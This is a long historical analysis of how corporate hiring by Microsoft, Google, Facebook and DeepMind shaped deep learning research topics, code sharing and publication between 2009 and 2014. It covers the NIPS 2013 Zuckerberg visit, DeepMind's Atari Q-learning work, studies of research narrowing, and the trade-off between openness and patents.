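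The first substantial reply came from someone who had run a different workshop that day, on probabilistic models for large data sets. They said that no conference organiser had invited Zuckerberg. He had registered like anyone else, and the deep learning workshop's organisers, including Bengio, had put him on the programme. The commenter added that people who wanted technical talks from industry could have heard speakers from Amazon, Google and Facebook in the other workshop. Sergey accepted the correction and said he had assumed that such a public visit would involve the whole conference.

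A NIPS organiser, writing in a personal capacity, confirmed the facts and said the conference had learned of the visit only a day or two before it began. The organiser said that sponsors could never buy an invited talk, and that the session had directly affected only two of the 35 workshops, the host and the one that gave up its room. Any other effect, the organiser said, came from people choosing to see Zuckerberg.

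The timetable supports this account, because NeurIPS planned to tell workshop organisers by 14 August whether it had accepted their proposals, before Facebook had a deep learning group. Workshops are useful to a new subject because they are independent, and that independence also let the organisers of this one invite whomever they liked, including one of the best-known executives in the world. Deep learning researchers had held their unofficial satellite meeting six years earlier.

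The figure of two in 35 is less helpful because it is a count of rooms and excludes the people who left the other 33. Welling acknowledged that some workshops were "temporarily under-attended", and the NIPS organiser conceded that the complaint about disruption still stood. Moving such a visitor to the main programme would have avoided the competition between sessions, but the organiser said it would also have looked like favouritism towards a company.

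Welling's reply addressed how companies were affecting the field. He found the visit "super exciting" and listed the benefits of industry's interest. Students found good jobs, at higher salaries than his own. Companies funded fundamental research through grants to professors, and covered a good part of the conference's registration fees, meals and student awards. Some, especially Microsoft, let their staff serve as reviewers and programme chairs. Progress might also come to depend on data and computing that only companies had.

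Welling also saw drawbacks. He asked whether, if Facebook's face recognition system was as good as Zuckerberg said, anyone outside the company would get the trained network, or the data and algorithm needed to repeat the result. Astronomers and mathematicians often helped judge his grant applications in the Netherlands, and they kept asking him what he called "the Google question", which was why they should pay for research that Google could do with far more resources. He also said some of the best students would work on placing adverts when they might have worked on serious diseases, though he thought that was their choice. His co-chair, Zoubin Ghahramani, agreed with all of it.

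Welling and the two bloggers largely agreed. Both sides welcomed company researchers who took part as researchers, and the bloggers called Microsoft Research "a wonder". Both worried that the largest data sets and the best results would end up where nobody could check them. Welling also wrote that NIPS should not become a publicity and recruitment event for big companies, which was most of what the original post had asked for.

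They disagreed about how to prevent it. Welling saw corporate involvement on this scale as an experiment for the community to reassess every year. The bloggers wanted a firm cultural boundary. They objected that Zuckerberg had been given a stage because he was rich and powerful, and nobody really answered that objection. Whether he had paid the registration fee was irrelevant to it.

Access to data was the larger of their two worries. NIPS could easily have made a rule about guards and celebrity guests, but that would not have affected access to data. Welling's question about the face recognition system would have been just as pressing if a junior Facebook engineer had presented the work.

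### DeepMind before the sale

Facebook already had a billion users and wanted a laboratory when LeCun joined. DeepMind's founders, by contrast, started with the aim of developing general artificial intelligence and raised money from investors to pursue it. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded the company in London in 2010. MIT Technology Review put the founding two years before the sale to Google, but the company's accounts begin in September 2010. Hassabis had been a chess prodigy, a game designer and a neuroscientist. Legg had taken his doctorate in Lugano while working at IDSIA, Schmidhuber's institute, according to *Google acquires artificial intelligence start-up for 500 million dollars* (2014), published by IDSIA's partner university, USI.

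By the end of 2013 DeepMind had about 50 employees and no product. Few people outside the field had heard of it, although it had been one of the four bidders for DNNresearch a year earlier. Bengio estimated that its staff included about a dozen of the world's 50 or so deep learning experts.

Several of the DeepMind researchers had come from groups already prominent in deep learning. Volodymyr Mnih was the Toronto student whose software for graphics processors had helped the speech researchers. Alex Graves had worked at IDSIA and then with Hinton, and had the best result on the TIMIT speech test. Koray Kavukcuoglu had been a student of LeCun's. Martin Riedmiller was a professor in Freiburg who had used reinforcement learning to drive slot cars from video images.

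In *What is going on with DeepMind and Google?*, Braun compared DeepMind with two earlier companies, WhizBang! Labs in the late 1990s and BIOwulf a few years later. Both had hired many bright researchers by promising they could work on whatever interested them. He wrote that such companies often closed after a few years because the researchers did that and neglected the business. He thought DeepMind would probably have closed too if nobody had bought it.

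### What the Atari program learned

Mnih presented DeepMind's best-known early result at the workshop in a 19-minute talk, and VideoLectures' *NIPS Workshops, Lake Tahoe 2013* (2013) lists the recording. The paper, *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013), came out the same month. It describes a convolutional network trained to play seven games for the Atari 2600, a home console of the late 1970s and 1980s. The program received the screen image, changes in the score, a signal when the game ended and a list of possible joystick actions, but not the rules.

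In reinforcement learning, a program chooses actions and receives rewards, which may come long after the actions that earned them. Bengio compared this to learning your grade on a test without finding out which answers were wrong. The DeepMind network estimated Q(s, a), the total future reward to expect from taking action a in situation s and playing as well as possible from then on. Each step of delay multiplied a reward by a number γ below 1, so later rewards counted for less. Given the exact values of Q, a program could play perfectly by always choosing the action with the highest value.

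The network learned Q by comparing its estimates at successive moments. After an action that earned reward r and led to a new situation s′, the program computed a target

y = r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

and changed the weights to make (y − Q(s, a))² smaller. Suppose that γ is 0.9 and the network gives "move left" a value of 3. The move earns nothing, but the best action in the next situation has a value of 5. The target is then 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so the estimate for moving left rises from 3 towards 4.5. Over many games, the value of hitting the ball works its way back to the moves that put the bat in the right place.

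The network took the last four frames as input because a single frame does not show which way a ball is moving. The group shrank each frame to 84 by 84 greyscale pixels. The frames had to be square because the group used code from the Toronto ImageNet work to run convolutions on graphics processors. The network had two convolutional layers, a fully connected layer of 256 units and one output for each possible action.

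Many researchers had given up on combining reinforcement learning with neural networks. About twenty years earlier, TD-Gammon, a program with a small neural network, had learned to play backgammon at the highest level, but similar attempts at chess and Go went less well. Other researchers then showed that Q-learning with a neural network could diverge, with its estimates getting steadily worse. Most of the field moved to linear methods with better convergence guarantees. LeCun had complained in 2007 about much the same preference among kernel researchers.

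The trouble arises partly because a program's own play determines what it learns from. If it comes to favour moving left, nearly all its new examples show the left side of the screen. Successive frames are also almost identical, and training works best on varied examples. Mnih and his co-authors stored the most recent million frames of play and trained on small random samples of them, a technique called experience replay. Other researchers had already used it with simple networks that did not work from raw pixels.

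With the same design and settings for every game, the program beat all earlier methods on six of the seven games. It beat an expert human player on Breakout, Enduro and Pong, but did less well on Q*bert and Space Invaders, where the best strategy is harder to see. During training, the researchers counted every gain in score as 1 and every loss as −1. This let them use the same settings throughout, but the program could not distinguish large rewards from small ones. The textbook-style survey *Learning to Play* (2026) credits the paper with human-level play on six games, apparently confusing the two comparisons. According to the survey, researchers did not report success on a set of 57 games until 2020.

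Braun called the demonstration technically impressive but close to the published state of the art. That is a fair description of the individual parts, nearly all of which Mnih and colleagues credit to earlier work. But earlier programs had mostly depended on hand-designed features, while DeepMind's learned its own from the screen in seven games. It was also good evidence that the methods behind the speech and ImageNet results could help a program choose actions as well as recognise things.

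### The sale to Google

Google bought DeepMind on 26 January 2014 and did not disclose the price. MIT Technology Review reported more than $400 million that week, and USI reported about $500 million in February. *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics*, a much later article in The Spectator, gives $650 million and says that Hassabis received $136 million of it. The highest figure may be the best informed, since the early reports relied on rumour, but none is certain. These figures equal $8 million to $13 million for each of DeepMind's roughly 50 employees, slightly less than Google had paid per person for DNNresearch.

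Facebook had also wanted to buy DeepMind. In an interview, LeCun said that reinforcement learning, DeepMind's speciality, could choose the stories in a user's news feed, with a click on the "Like" button as the reward.

Accounts differ on why Facebook lost. USI, citing analysts who had spoken to the *Financial Times*, says that Google offered better terms. Braun heard from people at the workshop that the talks had led nowhere, and guessed that Facebook preferred to hire a few researchers rather than buy the company. In Sebastian Mallaby's book about Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine*, as described in the LessWrong post *Book review*, Facebook offered more money than Google, but Hassabis turned Zuckerberg down because he failed to see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. Elon Musk, who had invested in DeepMind, also tried to buy it.

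The first and last of these accounts are compatible if "terms" covers more than the price. Google let DeepMind stay in London and let Hassabis pursue, as The Spectator puts it, "more or less whatever he liked". For founders with a distant goal and no product, these terms could easily have mattered more than a higher bid. But the story about Zuckerberg should be treated with some caution, because it flatters Hassabis and came out long after DeepMind became famous.

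According to press reports of the sale, the founders also asked for an ethics board to oversee how Google used their technology, and Google agreed to create one. Google never published the members' names, so outsiders could not tell whether the board had any influence.

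## The cases compared: how company hiring affected what was studied

By early 2014 Microsoft, Google and Facebook had all drawn leading deep learning researchers into their work, on quite different terms:

| Case | Who made the first move | What the company offered | What the researchers kept | What they worked on next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2009–2011 | Li Deng of Microsoft and Hinton, together | Internships, voice search recordings and a working recogniser | The students' places at Toronto | Speech with large vocabularies |
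| Google Brain, 2011 | Ng, who was already consulting for Google | Computers, engineers and data | Ng's Stanford group and Le's dissertation topic | Unlabelled YouTube frames, then labelled images and speech |
| DNNresearch, 2012–2013 | Baidu, though Google won the auction | $44 million and the chance to run much larger models | Hinton's part-time university post | Word vectors, in Sutskever's case |
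| Facebook, 2013 | Facebook, which called LeCun and Bengio for advice | A new laboratory to direct, in New York | LeCun's part-time professorship and his students | A broad programme, at a company interested in faces and the news feed |
| DeepMind, 2014 | Unclear, since Google and Facebook both wanted to buy it | Probably $400 million or more, and freedom over research | The London office and the goal of general AI | More games, including Go |

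Most of these researchers had chosen their problem before the companies hired them. The Toronto students had recognised phones on TIMIT before Microsoft gave them recordings from voice search. Ng's group was learning features from unlabelled data at Stanford before it did so at Google, and DeepMind had its Atari program before Google bought it. Sutskever had worked on sequences since at least 2007, before he moved from photographs to words. The companies mostly changed the scale of the work and its practical details, such as the use of senones in Microsoft's recogniser.

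### Two explanations for the change of direction

During these years and afterwards, deep learning researchers came to rely on large labelled data sets and heavy computing, and put less effort into unsupervised learning and models of the brain. Company hiring is one explanation for this shift. A company that owns large data sets and thousands of machines will favour methods that use them, and its managers will eventually want something for a product. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, review economic models consistent with this explanation. In one of them, firms compete to develop whatever pays soonest and neglect research that would be worth more in the long run.

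The rival explanation is that the results alone would have led any sensible researcher, whoever their employer, to study networks trained on labels. These networks did best at speech recognition and won the ImageNet contest.

Timing can help show whether hiring or research results changed what was studied. If hiring caused the change, it should come after the hiring and be strongest among people who joined companies. If results caused it, it should follow the results and appear just as clearly in groups without company backing. The two causes can never be fully separated, because companies helped produce some of the results. Some of Microsoft's, for example, came from voice search recordings that no university had. A company may also lead university researchers to change subject without ever employing them.

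### What had changed by the end of 2013

Research results explain the move away from unsupervised learning better than company hiring does. Cireşan's group and the Toronto ImageNet winners had both trained networks without unsupervised pre-training before any company bid for DNNresearch, and the ImageNet photographs came from a university project.

Google was training its largest network on unlabelled frames from YouTube videos in those years, so any influence it had on the field would have favoured unsupervised learning.

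The effect of company hiring on speech recognition research is harder to judge. The finding that pre-training mattered little when labels were plentiful came largely from Microsoft, but a university group with enough graphics processors could have found the same on the Switchboard recordings, probably more slowly.

Companies seem to have sped up the move to heavy computing without starting it. Researchers at IDSIA and Toronto were using graphics processors by 2010, and Ng's Stanford group later repeated the YouTube experiment on three machines.

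The case that companies influenced research is stronger for work on models of the brain. LeCun's job at Facebook presumably left him less time for computational neuroscience, which he had said he could not do in industry. But before most of the hiring, the 2010 NIPS panel had complained that there was too much work on classification.

The number of people involved was also small. Google Brain had fewer than ten members when it left Google X, and DNNresearch had three. By 2013, companies could influence thousands of other researchers only by example or by the hope of a job.

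### Researchers' careers before and after 2013

In *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, Bao, Lu and Li (2026) took 5,359 researchers who had published at NIPS or ICML between 2003 and 2012 and tracked their papers at the two conferences until 2022. For each year, a program compared the titles and abstracts of a researcher's new papers with those of their earlier ones and produced a persistence score from 0 to 100. A researcher who switched from kernels to neural networks on the same problem would score lower than one who kept using kernels.

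In simplified form, their model was

impactᵢₜ = β₁Pᵢₜ + β₂(Pᵢₜ × Aₜ) + controls + αᵢ + γₜ

where Pᵢₜ is the persistence of researcher i in year t, and Aₜ is 1 from 2013 onwards and 0 before. Impact is the average citation rank of the researcher's papers that year, from 0 to 100, among papers at the same conference. The term αᵢ absorbs whatever stays constant about a person, such as ability, and γₜ absorbs whatever affected everyone in a given year. The controls cover earlier performance and co-authors. The number of interest is β₂, which measures how much the reward for persistence changed after 2012.

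After 2012, the estimate was −0.177, meaning that ten more points of persistence went with a citation rank about 1.8 points lower. The same increase still went with roughly 0.28 more papers a year. The citation effect shrank by about a fifth when Bao and colleagues ranked each paper only against others on the same topic from the same year, so some of it reflected how popular the topics were. In a separate test on 926 matched pairs of researchers, the more persistent ones ranked about one point lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

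The citation penalty for researchers who kept to their old subjects was close to zero from 2013 to 2015, when Google and Facebook made their best-known deals. It then grew, reaching about 2.8 points for every ten points of persistence in 2022. This timing counts against any account in which the ImageNet result, or the hiring, transformed the whole field at once.

The results do not show which of the two explanations is right, because the model has no variable for an author's employer. A researcher who changed subject after joining Google counts the same as one who changed subject at a university. Adding employers to the data would test the explanations fairly directly. The score also measures only how much researchers changed subject, so a low score could mean a move to deep learning or to something else.

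### Topics in company and university papers

*Industry and Academic Research in Computer Vision* (Kotseruba, Papagelis and Tsotsos, 2021) examined 14,686 papers from five leading vision conferences between 2010 and 2019. The share with at least one company author rose from under 20% to over 40%. Nearly all of the growth came from papers that company and university researchers wrote together, which rose from 15% to 37% of the total. Most of the growth came after about 2016. Among the 100 most influential authors, judged by their position in the network of co-authors, the share with a company affiliation rose from 20% to nearly 60%.

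A program then sorted the papers into 20 topics by the words in their titles and abstracts, and the researchers plotted each topic's share of company papers and of university papers over time. The curves were similar. Company and university researchers both worked increasingly on deep convolutional networks and lost interest in hand-designed local features.

This is good evidence for the results explanation, especially because university groups such as Malik's took up convolutional networks within about a year of the Toronto result, about three years before company authors became much more common at vision conferences.

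The comparison is less precise than it looks. Only 548 of the papers had company authors alone, while 3,399 had both company and university authors, so the company curves include a good deal of university work. Twenty topics are also too few to show every change that matters here. For example, a method that learns from unlabelled video and one that needs a million labels could both count as action recognition.

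Similar curves could even mean that companies were influencing everyone. Kotseruba and colleagues point out that researchers may choose topics that improve their chances of a job in industry, and that company grants presumably fund research that interests the company. They could not measure either effect.

*Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* (Work, 2016) gives some idea of how companies might influence research. It draws on interviews with 12 machine learning researchers in the United States, Canada and Britain in the summer of 2016. Interviewees suggested others to interview, so the sample is not representative. One academic described reviewers who wrote things like "you didn't run experiments on Atari, we should reject this paper". The academic blamed DeepMind's influence on the field, even when the reviewer did not work there.

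If that account is right, a company changed what university researchers had to do without hiring them. The change was not towards labelled data or products, since Atari games come with no labelled examples and Google did not sell the games. A company can therefore influence research without making it more commercial, at least when its laboratory has as much freedom as DeepMind had.

In Work, a researcher in industry said it was impossible to tell whether people were copying company papers or had simply started to ask the same questions. Many of the interviewees said their own research had not fundamentally changed when they joined a company. One felt less pressure over the direction of their research than at a university, where there was always another paper to produce and another grant form to fill in. But another was going back to academia because their company had turned to outside clients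 and shorter projects. Their experience evidently depended a great deal on the employer and on how well its other business was doing.

### Whether AI research became narrower

Klinger and colleagues looked at AI as a whole, using papers posted on arXiv up to August 2020. A program extracted several hundred topics from the abstracts, and they calculated diversity in three ways. One of these, the Rao–Stirling index, is

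D = Σᵢ Σⱼ sᵢ sⱼ dᵢⱼ

where sᵢ is the share of research on topic i, and dᵢⱼ is the distance between topics i and j, which is large when they rarely occur in the same papers. For two equally common topics at a distance of 1, D is 0.5. If one of them grows to 90% of the total, D falls to 0.18. If they stay equally common but are only 0.2 apart, D is 0.1. A field can therefore become narrower because one topic takes over or because its topics come to resemble each other.

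By this index, the diversity of AI research rose strongly after 2012, during the first years of the deep learning boom, and levelled off from 2017. Any narrowing came well after the deals of 2011 to 2014, and by then far more people and companies were involved.

In samples of papers from after 2015, those with company authors covered a narrower range of topics than the rest on all three measures of diversity. Companies specialised in advertising, recommendation systems and software for graphics processors, while universities did relatively more on medical images, healthcare and ethics. This fits Welling's worry about students working on adverts instead of diseases.

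But the same study found that, after allowing for the number of papers, the institutions with the least diverse research included MIT, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and Stanford as well as Google and Microsoft. The estimates for single institutions are imprecise. If they are right, the leading universities may have been following the companies, with which several of them often collaborated, or both groups may have been following the same results.

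### What happened to people who moved

Following individual researchers through a change of job gives better evidence of company influence. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, traced the careers of about 150,000 computer science researchers. They compared people who joined one of six large firms (Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and IBM) with people who took tenure-track university posts. Five years later, the number of AI papers by those at the firms had fallen by about 46%, and the number of their other computer science papers by about 65%, relative to those at universities.

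A researcher who would otherwise have published ten papers in AI and ten in other areas would publish about 5.4 in AI and 3.5 in other areas after joining a firm, so the share in AI would rise from 50% to about 61%. The explanation based on results does not easily account for this rise, because university researchers could read the same results.

Other explanations are possible. People who later joined the firms were already increasing their AI output before they moved, so some may have been changing direction anyway. Firms may also be more willing to let staff publish on AI than on other subjects. "AI" here means any paper at one of 24 conferences, so this measure doesn't show whether researchers used labelled data or cared about the brain.

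Miserocchi and colleagues also tested whether AI papers help people get these jobs. Using ICLR's public reviews, they compared authors whose first submission was accepted between 2017 and 2020 with similar authors whose papers received similar ratings but were rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of the six firms by 3 percentage points after a year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the following two years. The effect was largest for students and postdoctoral researchers, which gave them good reason to choose subjects that ICLR would accept, though the study does not show how many did so.

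Professors' departures could also affect the students who stayed at university. Metz (2019) reports in *When the A.I. Professor Leaves, Students Suffer, Study Says* that over about 15 years, 153 AI professors at North American universities left for industry and another 68 moved but kept a part-time university role. Only about three in ten of those who moved, then, had an arrangement like Hinton's or LeCun's.

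The study behind those figures, Gofman and Jin's *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (2024), found that students at the affected universities founded fewer AI start-ups and raised less money. Simon Business School's *The AI brain drain* adds that the effect was largest for doctoral students and for students who arrived after the professor had left. This is only indirect evidence about research topics, since it concerns start-ups. But Gofman and Jin favor the explanation that students missed out on knowledge the professors would have passed on, and the same loss could affect what doctoral students are able to study.

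### Whether the hiring was a cycle

Most of Work's interviewees were not worried about universities losing people, because they expected the hiring to reverse. AI had been through booms before, and they thought companies would lose interest when the economy changed and many researchers would return to universities. Half of the interviewees also pointed out that universities had too few posts for everyone with a doctorate. Their confidence was reasonable for people who knew the field's history, and one of them had recently returned to a university after a company laid off their whole research group.

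Researchers had not returned to academia in large numbers by 2021. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, linked published papers to US Census employment records for 42,000 AI researchers. The share working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. The share of academics leaving for industry each year rose from 2.2% to 3.4% over the 2010s and early 2020s. About 70% of those who left remained in industry over the next five years, so some did go back, but far fewer than the interviewees expected.

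Higher pay in industry made returning to a university less attractive. The top 1% of AI researchers in industry earned about $595,000 in 2001 and $1.94 million in 2021, after adjusting for inflation. For the top 1% in universities, earnings rose from $301,000 to $392,000 over the same period.

New graduates also became more likely to join large firms and less likely to take tenure-track posts. Miserocchi and colleagues studied people who completed doctorates and went on to publish in computer science. They found that three years after graduating, 5% of the 2005 graduates were at the six large firms and 26% were in tenure-track posts. For 2020 graduates, the figures were 11% and 15%.

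The purchase of DNNresearch and the hiring of LeCun were prominent examples of a much longer trend. Nearly half of the AI researchers in the Census data already worked in industry in 2001, before the CIFAR programme existed. The flow of researchers under 40 to large, long-established firms increased again after 2017, when Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind most later language models. Universities kept contributing, and industry's share of AI papers rose only from 27% to 32% over the two decades.

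In a 2016 interview, a researcher gave Work a better comparison than the business cycle. Computer chip manufacturing was once an academic field, the researcher said, but it moved into industry and stayed there.

By 2023 several researchers were describing a lasting division of labour between companies and universities. For *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning*, Goldblum, Anandkumar and colleagues (2023) asked a group of researchers whether academics were "screwed", and most who answered directly said no. Welling thought companies were probably the best place for engineering ever larger models, while universities could do exploratory and theoretical work better. Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon said that, at worst, the situation resembled research on web search, where universities did the most exciting work until Google overtook them and academics moved on to other subjects,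 including neural networks.

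## The cases compared: how company hiring affected publication and shared code

Deep learning researchers could share a paper describing their method, the code that carried it out, the training data, and the trained model, meaning the final values of all its weights. They could share any of these without the others. After the 2012 ImageNet contest, anyone could read the Toronto group's paper and get the photographs, but could not get the winning program or its 60 million trained weights. A researcher who joined a company could therefore keep publishing papers as before while sharing much less of their code, data and trained models.

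### What outsiders could use before the large purchases

A researcher who programmed a new network from scratch had to work out how the error depended on every weight. For a single unit with output y = tanh(wx), a target t and an error E = (y − t)², the answer is

dE/dw = 2(y − t)(1 − y²)x

This is easy enough by hand, but the formulas get longer with every layer. Mistakes can also be hard to notice, because a network with slightly wrong formulas may still learn something.

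Theano, free software that Bengio's group in Montreal had been developing since 2008, did this work automatically. The user wrote down a formula for the error, and Theano stored it as a series of simple operations, each with a built-in rule for its own derivative. Al-Rfou, Alain and colleagues (2016), in *Theano*, explain how the program combined these rules by working backwards from the error. If the input x first passes through a step g, then

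∂E/∂x = ∂E/∂g · ∂g/∂x

When g has 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the last factor is a table of a million numbers. Theano computed the product without storing the table. It then produced fast code for an ordinary processor or a graphics processor, depending on one setting. A student could try a new kind of unit by changing the formula and running the program again. The Montreal group's online tutorials also gave newcomers working programs to start from.

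Torch was slightly older and had closer links to companies. NEC Laboratories and Google Labs were developing an earlier version, Torch5, under a licence that let anyone use and change the code, according to its website (*What's Torch?*, 2008). *Torch7* (2011) presented a new version by Collobert, Kavukcuoglu and Farabet, who worked at the Idiap institute in Switzerland, NEC and New York University. A Torch user could define a network with 100 inputs, 1,000 hidden units and 10 outputs in five short lines of code. Autoencoders and K-means were included, so a beginner could try several of the methods that researchers were arguing about at the workshops.

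The Torch developers reran the speed tests from Theano's first paper and found Torch faster on most of them. The next year the Montreal group replied with improvements and new comparisons, which Bastien, Lamblin and colleagues (2012) describe in *Theano*. Each group could check the other's claims because both programs were public, and users of both got faster software. The developers did much of this work in their spare time. The Torch7 paper thanks its developers' wives and families for "staying nice" while they programmed at night.

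Krizhevsky put his code for convolutional networks online in June 2011, more than a year before the ImageNet win. According to the project's page, *cuda-convnet*, the code could reach 26% error on the small images of CIFAR-10 in 80 seconds and 11% in 75 minutes. The page gave the settings for both, so anyone with a suitable gaming card could repeat the results in an evening. Other people's use also improved the code. In July 2012 Krizhevsky fixed an error that had produced wrong gradients near the edges of images, and thanked Hannes Schulz for his help.

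The public code already had the max(0, x) units of the ImageNet network, but it lacked dropout and could not train on several graphics processors at once. Outsiders could use the papers to add some of the missing features. The software index ecosyste.ms lists a 2013 copy of the code in which a user added dropout and cited the Toronto group's paper on the method, *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, 2012). People outside the main research groups also wrote guides to the code, such as FastML's *Object recognition in images with cuda-convnet*.

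None of these programs came with a network already trained on ImageNet. In October 2013, a Berkeley group supplied one with *DeCAF* (Donahue, Jia and colleagues, 2013). The group extended Krizhevsky's code, trained its own copy of the Toronto network and released the weights. It wanted to help researchers who had too few labelled pictures to train a large network. These researchers could run their pictures through the trained network, record the output of one of its last hidden layers, and train a simple classifier on those numbers.

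The Berkeley researchers tested the network's features on a collection of about 100 categories, with 30 training pictures for each. A support vector machine using these features was right 86.9% of the time, compared with 84.3% for the best earlier method, which combined five kinds of hand-designed features. A smaller convolutional network trained without ImageNet reached only 65.5%. The Berkeley program computed the features without a graphics processor, at about 40 pictures a second on an ordinary eight-core machine. A laboratory with a few thousand pictures and no special hardware could now benefit from a network trained on more than a million.

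The same group released the first version of its successor, Caffe, in late 2013. Jia, Shelhamer and colleagues (2014), in *Caffe*, wrote that repeating a published result could take "months of work", and compared what the available programs offered:

| Software | Open code | Could train new networks | Came with trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theano, with the add-on Pylearn2 | Yes | Yes | No |
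| Torch7 | Yes | Yes | No |
| cuda-convnet | Yes | Yes | No |
| OverFeat, from LeCun's group | No | No | Yes |
| DeCAF | Yes | Yes, but slowly for large networks | Yes |
| Caffe | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Caffe's developers had an interest in this comparison, but its categories are factual and easy to check. OverFeat is a surprising entry because LeCun had long argued for open publication. His group shared a trained network but not the code for training it, so a university laboratory could also be selective about what it released. Anyone could use Caffe's code, but its trained networks were only for academic and other non-commercial work.

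Papers were also spreading faster. ICLR required authors to post theirs on arXiv, and many other researchers did so voluntarily. The DeCAF paper was on arXiv in October 2013, months before it was presented at ICML. Google's second word-vector paper appeared there the same month, about seven weeks before NIPS. In a later essay, *Time to rethink the publication process in machine learning*, Bengio wrote that conferences had once been important for circulating ideas quickly, but arXiv now did this much better. He also thought the faster pace had put more pressure on students and led to more careless papers.

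### What the companies shared and what they kept

By the end of 2013 the companies had published papers on most of their best-known projects, but they had shared little else:

| Project | Paper | Code | Data | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's speech recogniser | Yes | No | Not the Bing recordings, though others could use Switchboard | No |
| Google's YouTube network | Yes | No | No | No |
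| Google's word vectors | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Facebook's face recognition | Not yet | No | No | No |
| DeepMind's Atari program | Yes | No | Others could run the same games | No |

Microsoft had described its training method in detail in its speech papers, but kept its decoder private as well as its recordings.

Google published a paper on DistBelief, the system that trained its largest networks, but never released the code. Dean and Monga (2015) explained in *TensorFlow* that DistBelief depended so heavily on Google's internal systems that it was "nearly impossible to share research code externally". This explanation is believable, though it suited Google by leaving out any wish to keep an advantage over competitors. DistBelief ran across hundreds of machines and relied on other Google software to manage them, so the code alone would have been little use to a university. Google also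 built a replacement that others could use, TensorFlow, and released it in November 2015. By then DistBelief was four years old and had probably lost some of its commercial value.

In August 2013, Google released the word-vector program, word2vec, which ran on a single machine. In the announcement, *Learning the meaning behind words*, Mikolov, Sutskever and Le said they wanted other researchers to "take these models further". Users could look up the words closest to "France", or add and subtract word vectors. Paris minus France plus Italy gave a vector very close to the one for Rome.

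Google also published vectors for 3 million words and phrases, trained on about 100 billion words of news articles, but it did not publish the articles. The project's page, *word2vec*, directed people who wanted to train their own vectors to public text such as Wikipedia, which had a little over 3 billion words, about 3% as much. A trained model can partly make up for missing data, since users still get most of the practical benefit. But they could not check how the articles had affected the model, or retrain it without some of them.

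Facebook's laboratory was only a few weeks old at the end of 2013, so its lack of publications is weak evidence of its policy. The company did benefit from other people's openness, since by 2014 its researchers had worked with Berkeley on a project that used DeCAF or Caffe. Welling had asked online after the conference whether outsiders would get Facebook's face recognition network or its data, and his question was still unanswered.

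DeepMind published its Atari method before Google bought the company, although it was small and little known and could easily have kept everything secret. The games were already available, so another laboratory could write its own version of the program and compare scores, which was impossible with Bing queries. DeepMind also contributed to the public software Torch, whose copyright notice lists the company from 2012. Koray Kavukcuoglu had helped to write Torch7 at NEC before he joined DeepMind.

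Some people kept working on their public software after companies hired them. Krizhevsky was at Google from March 2013 until September 2017, and in July 2014 he released *cuda-convnet2*, a new version of his code that could train on several graphics processors. The code that had won the ImageNet contest stayed private until 2025. By 2016, Theano's listed developers included people at Google, Facebook and OpenAI, and about 250 people had contributed to it.

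### What the dropout patent covered

Google's patent on dropout, which the US patent office granted in August 2016, is broad. *System and method for addressing overfitting in a neural network* (Hinton, Krizhevsky and colleagues, 2016) covers training a network with dropout, whatever the probability of switching a unit off. Another claim covers the adjustment for testing, when all the units are on. If a unit was off half the time during training, the program halves its weights so that the next layer receives roughly the same input as in training. The patent lists convolutional networks, autoencoders and Boltzmann machines among the networks it applies to, which included most of those the field was using. Google received another patent with the same title in April 2021.

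The dropout patent gave Google a legal right over a technique widely used by students. It seems to have done little to discourage them, since dropout soon became a standard part of public software. Google also released TensorFlow under a licence that gives users rights to the patents its code relies on. Google may have wanted the dropout patent mainly for use against competitors that sued it. Even so, because companies patented some of the techniques they published, counting papers overstates how much they gave away.

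### Why companies published at all

Letting researchers publish helped companies recruit them. Researchers' papers are the main evidence other employers have of what they can do. Someone who agrees to stop publishing gives up credit for several years' work and becomes less valuable to the next employer, and so will want more pay. Deep learning experts were scarce enough to insist on publishing, and letting them do so often cost a company less than the extra pay.

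The researchers whom Work interviewed in 2016 gave similar reasons. They thought companies let researchers publish in order to attract others and appear at the forefront of the field. One said that a laboratory could get a bad reputation if it published too slowly. Another said their employer paid staff extra for papers but gave priority to new product features. Researchers at start-ups were less sure that they could spare the time, and one described being able to publish as the "prize" for the company's success.

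Recruitment also explains why companies were more willing to share papers than data. A paper carries its authors' names and helps their careers, whereas a researcher gets little credit for releasing a company's voice recordings. Releasing them would also help competitors and could expose customers' private searches. Code falls between the two. It can make its author well known, as Krizhevsky's did, but someone has to separate it from the company's other software and answer questions from users.

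A simpler explanation for some of this openness is that the basic method was often already public, as with Microsoft's speech work, so a company gained little by hiding its own version. This does not explain word2vec, a new method that Google's staff had developed and that Google could have kept secret. Google said it shared the method so that others would improve it. This partly happened, as volunteers soon wrote versions in other programming languages.

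Apple is a useful test because it published almost nothing. According to Work, researchers in companies and universities criticised it for this and often assumed that its research was not very advanced. In late 2016 Apple hired Ruslan Salakhutdinov, Hinton's former student, to direct its AI research. That December he announced at NIPS that Apple would let its researchers publish. This change fits the recruitment explanation, though a single company's change of policy is weak evidence.

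### Less openness since 2025

If companies publish mainly to attract scarce researchers, they should publish less when researchers become easier to find. Some of the largest laboratories have become more secretive even though researchers have not become easier to find. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for staff to get approval for papers, and could hold back "strategic" work on generative AI for six months. The company said its policies still allowed its teams to publish. That summer, *The New York Times* reported that Meta, formerly Facebook, had offered one young researcher about $250 million over four years. By comparison, Google had paid $44 million for all three people at DNNresearch.

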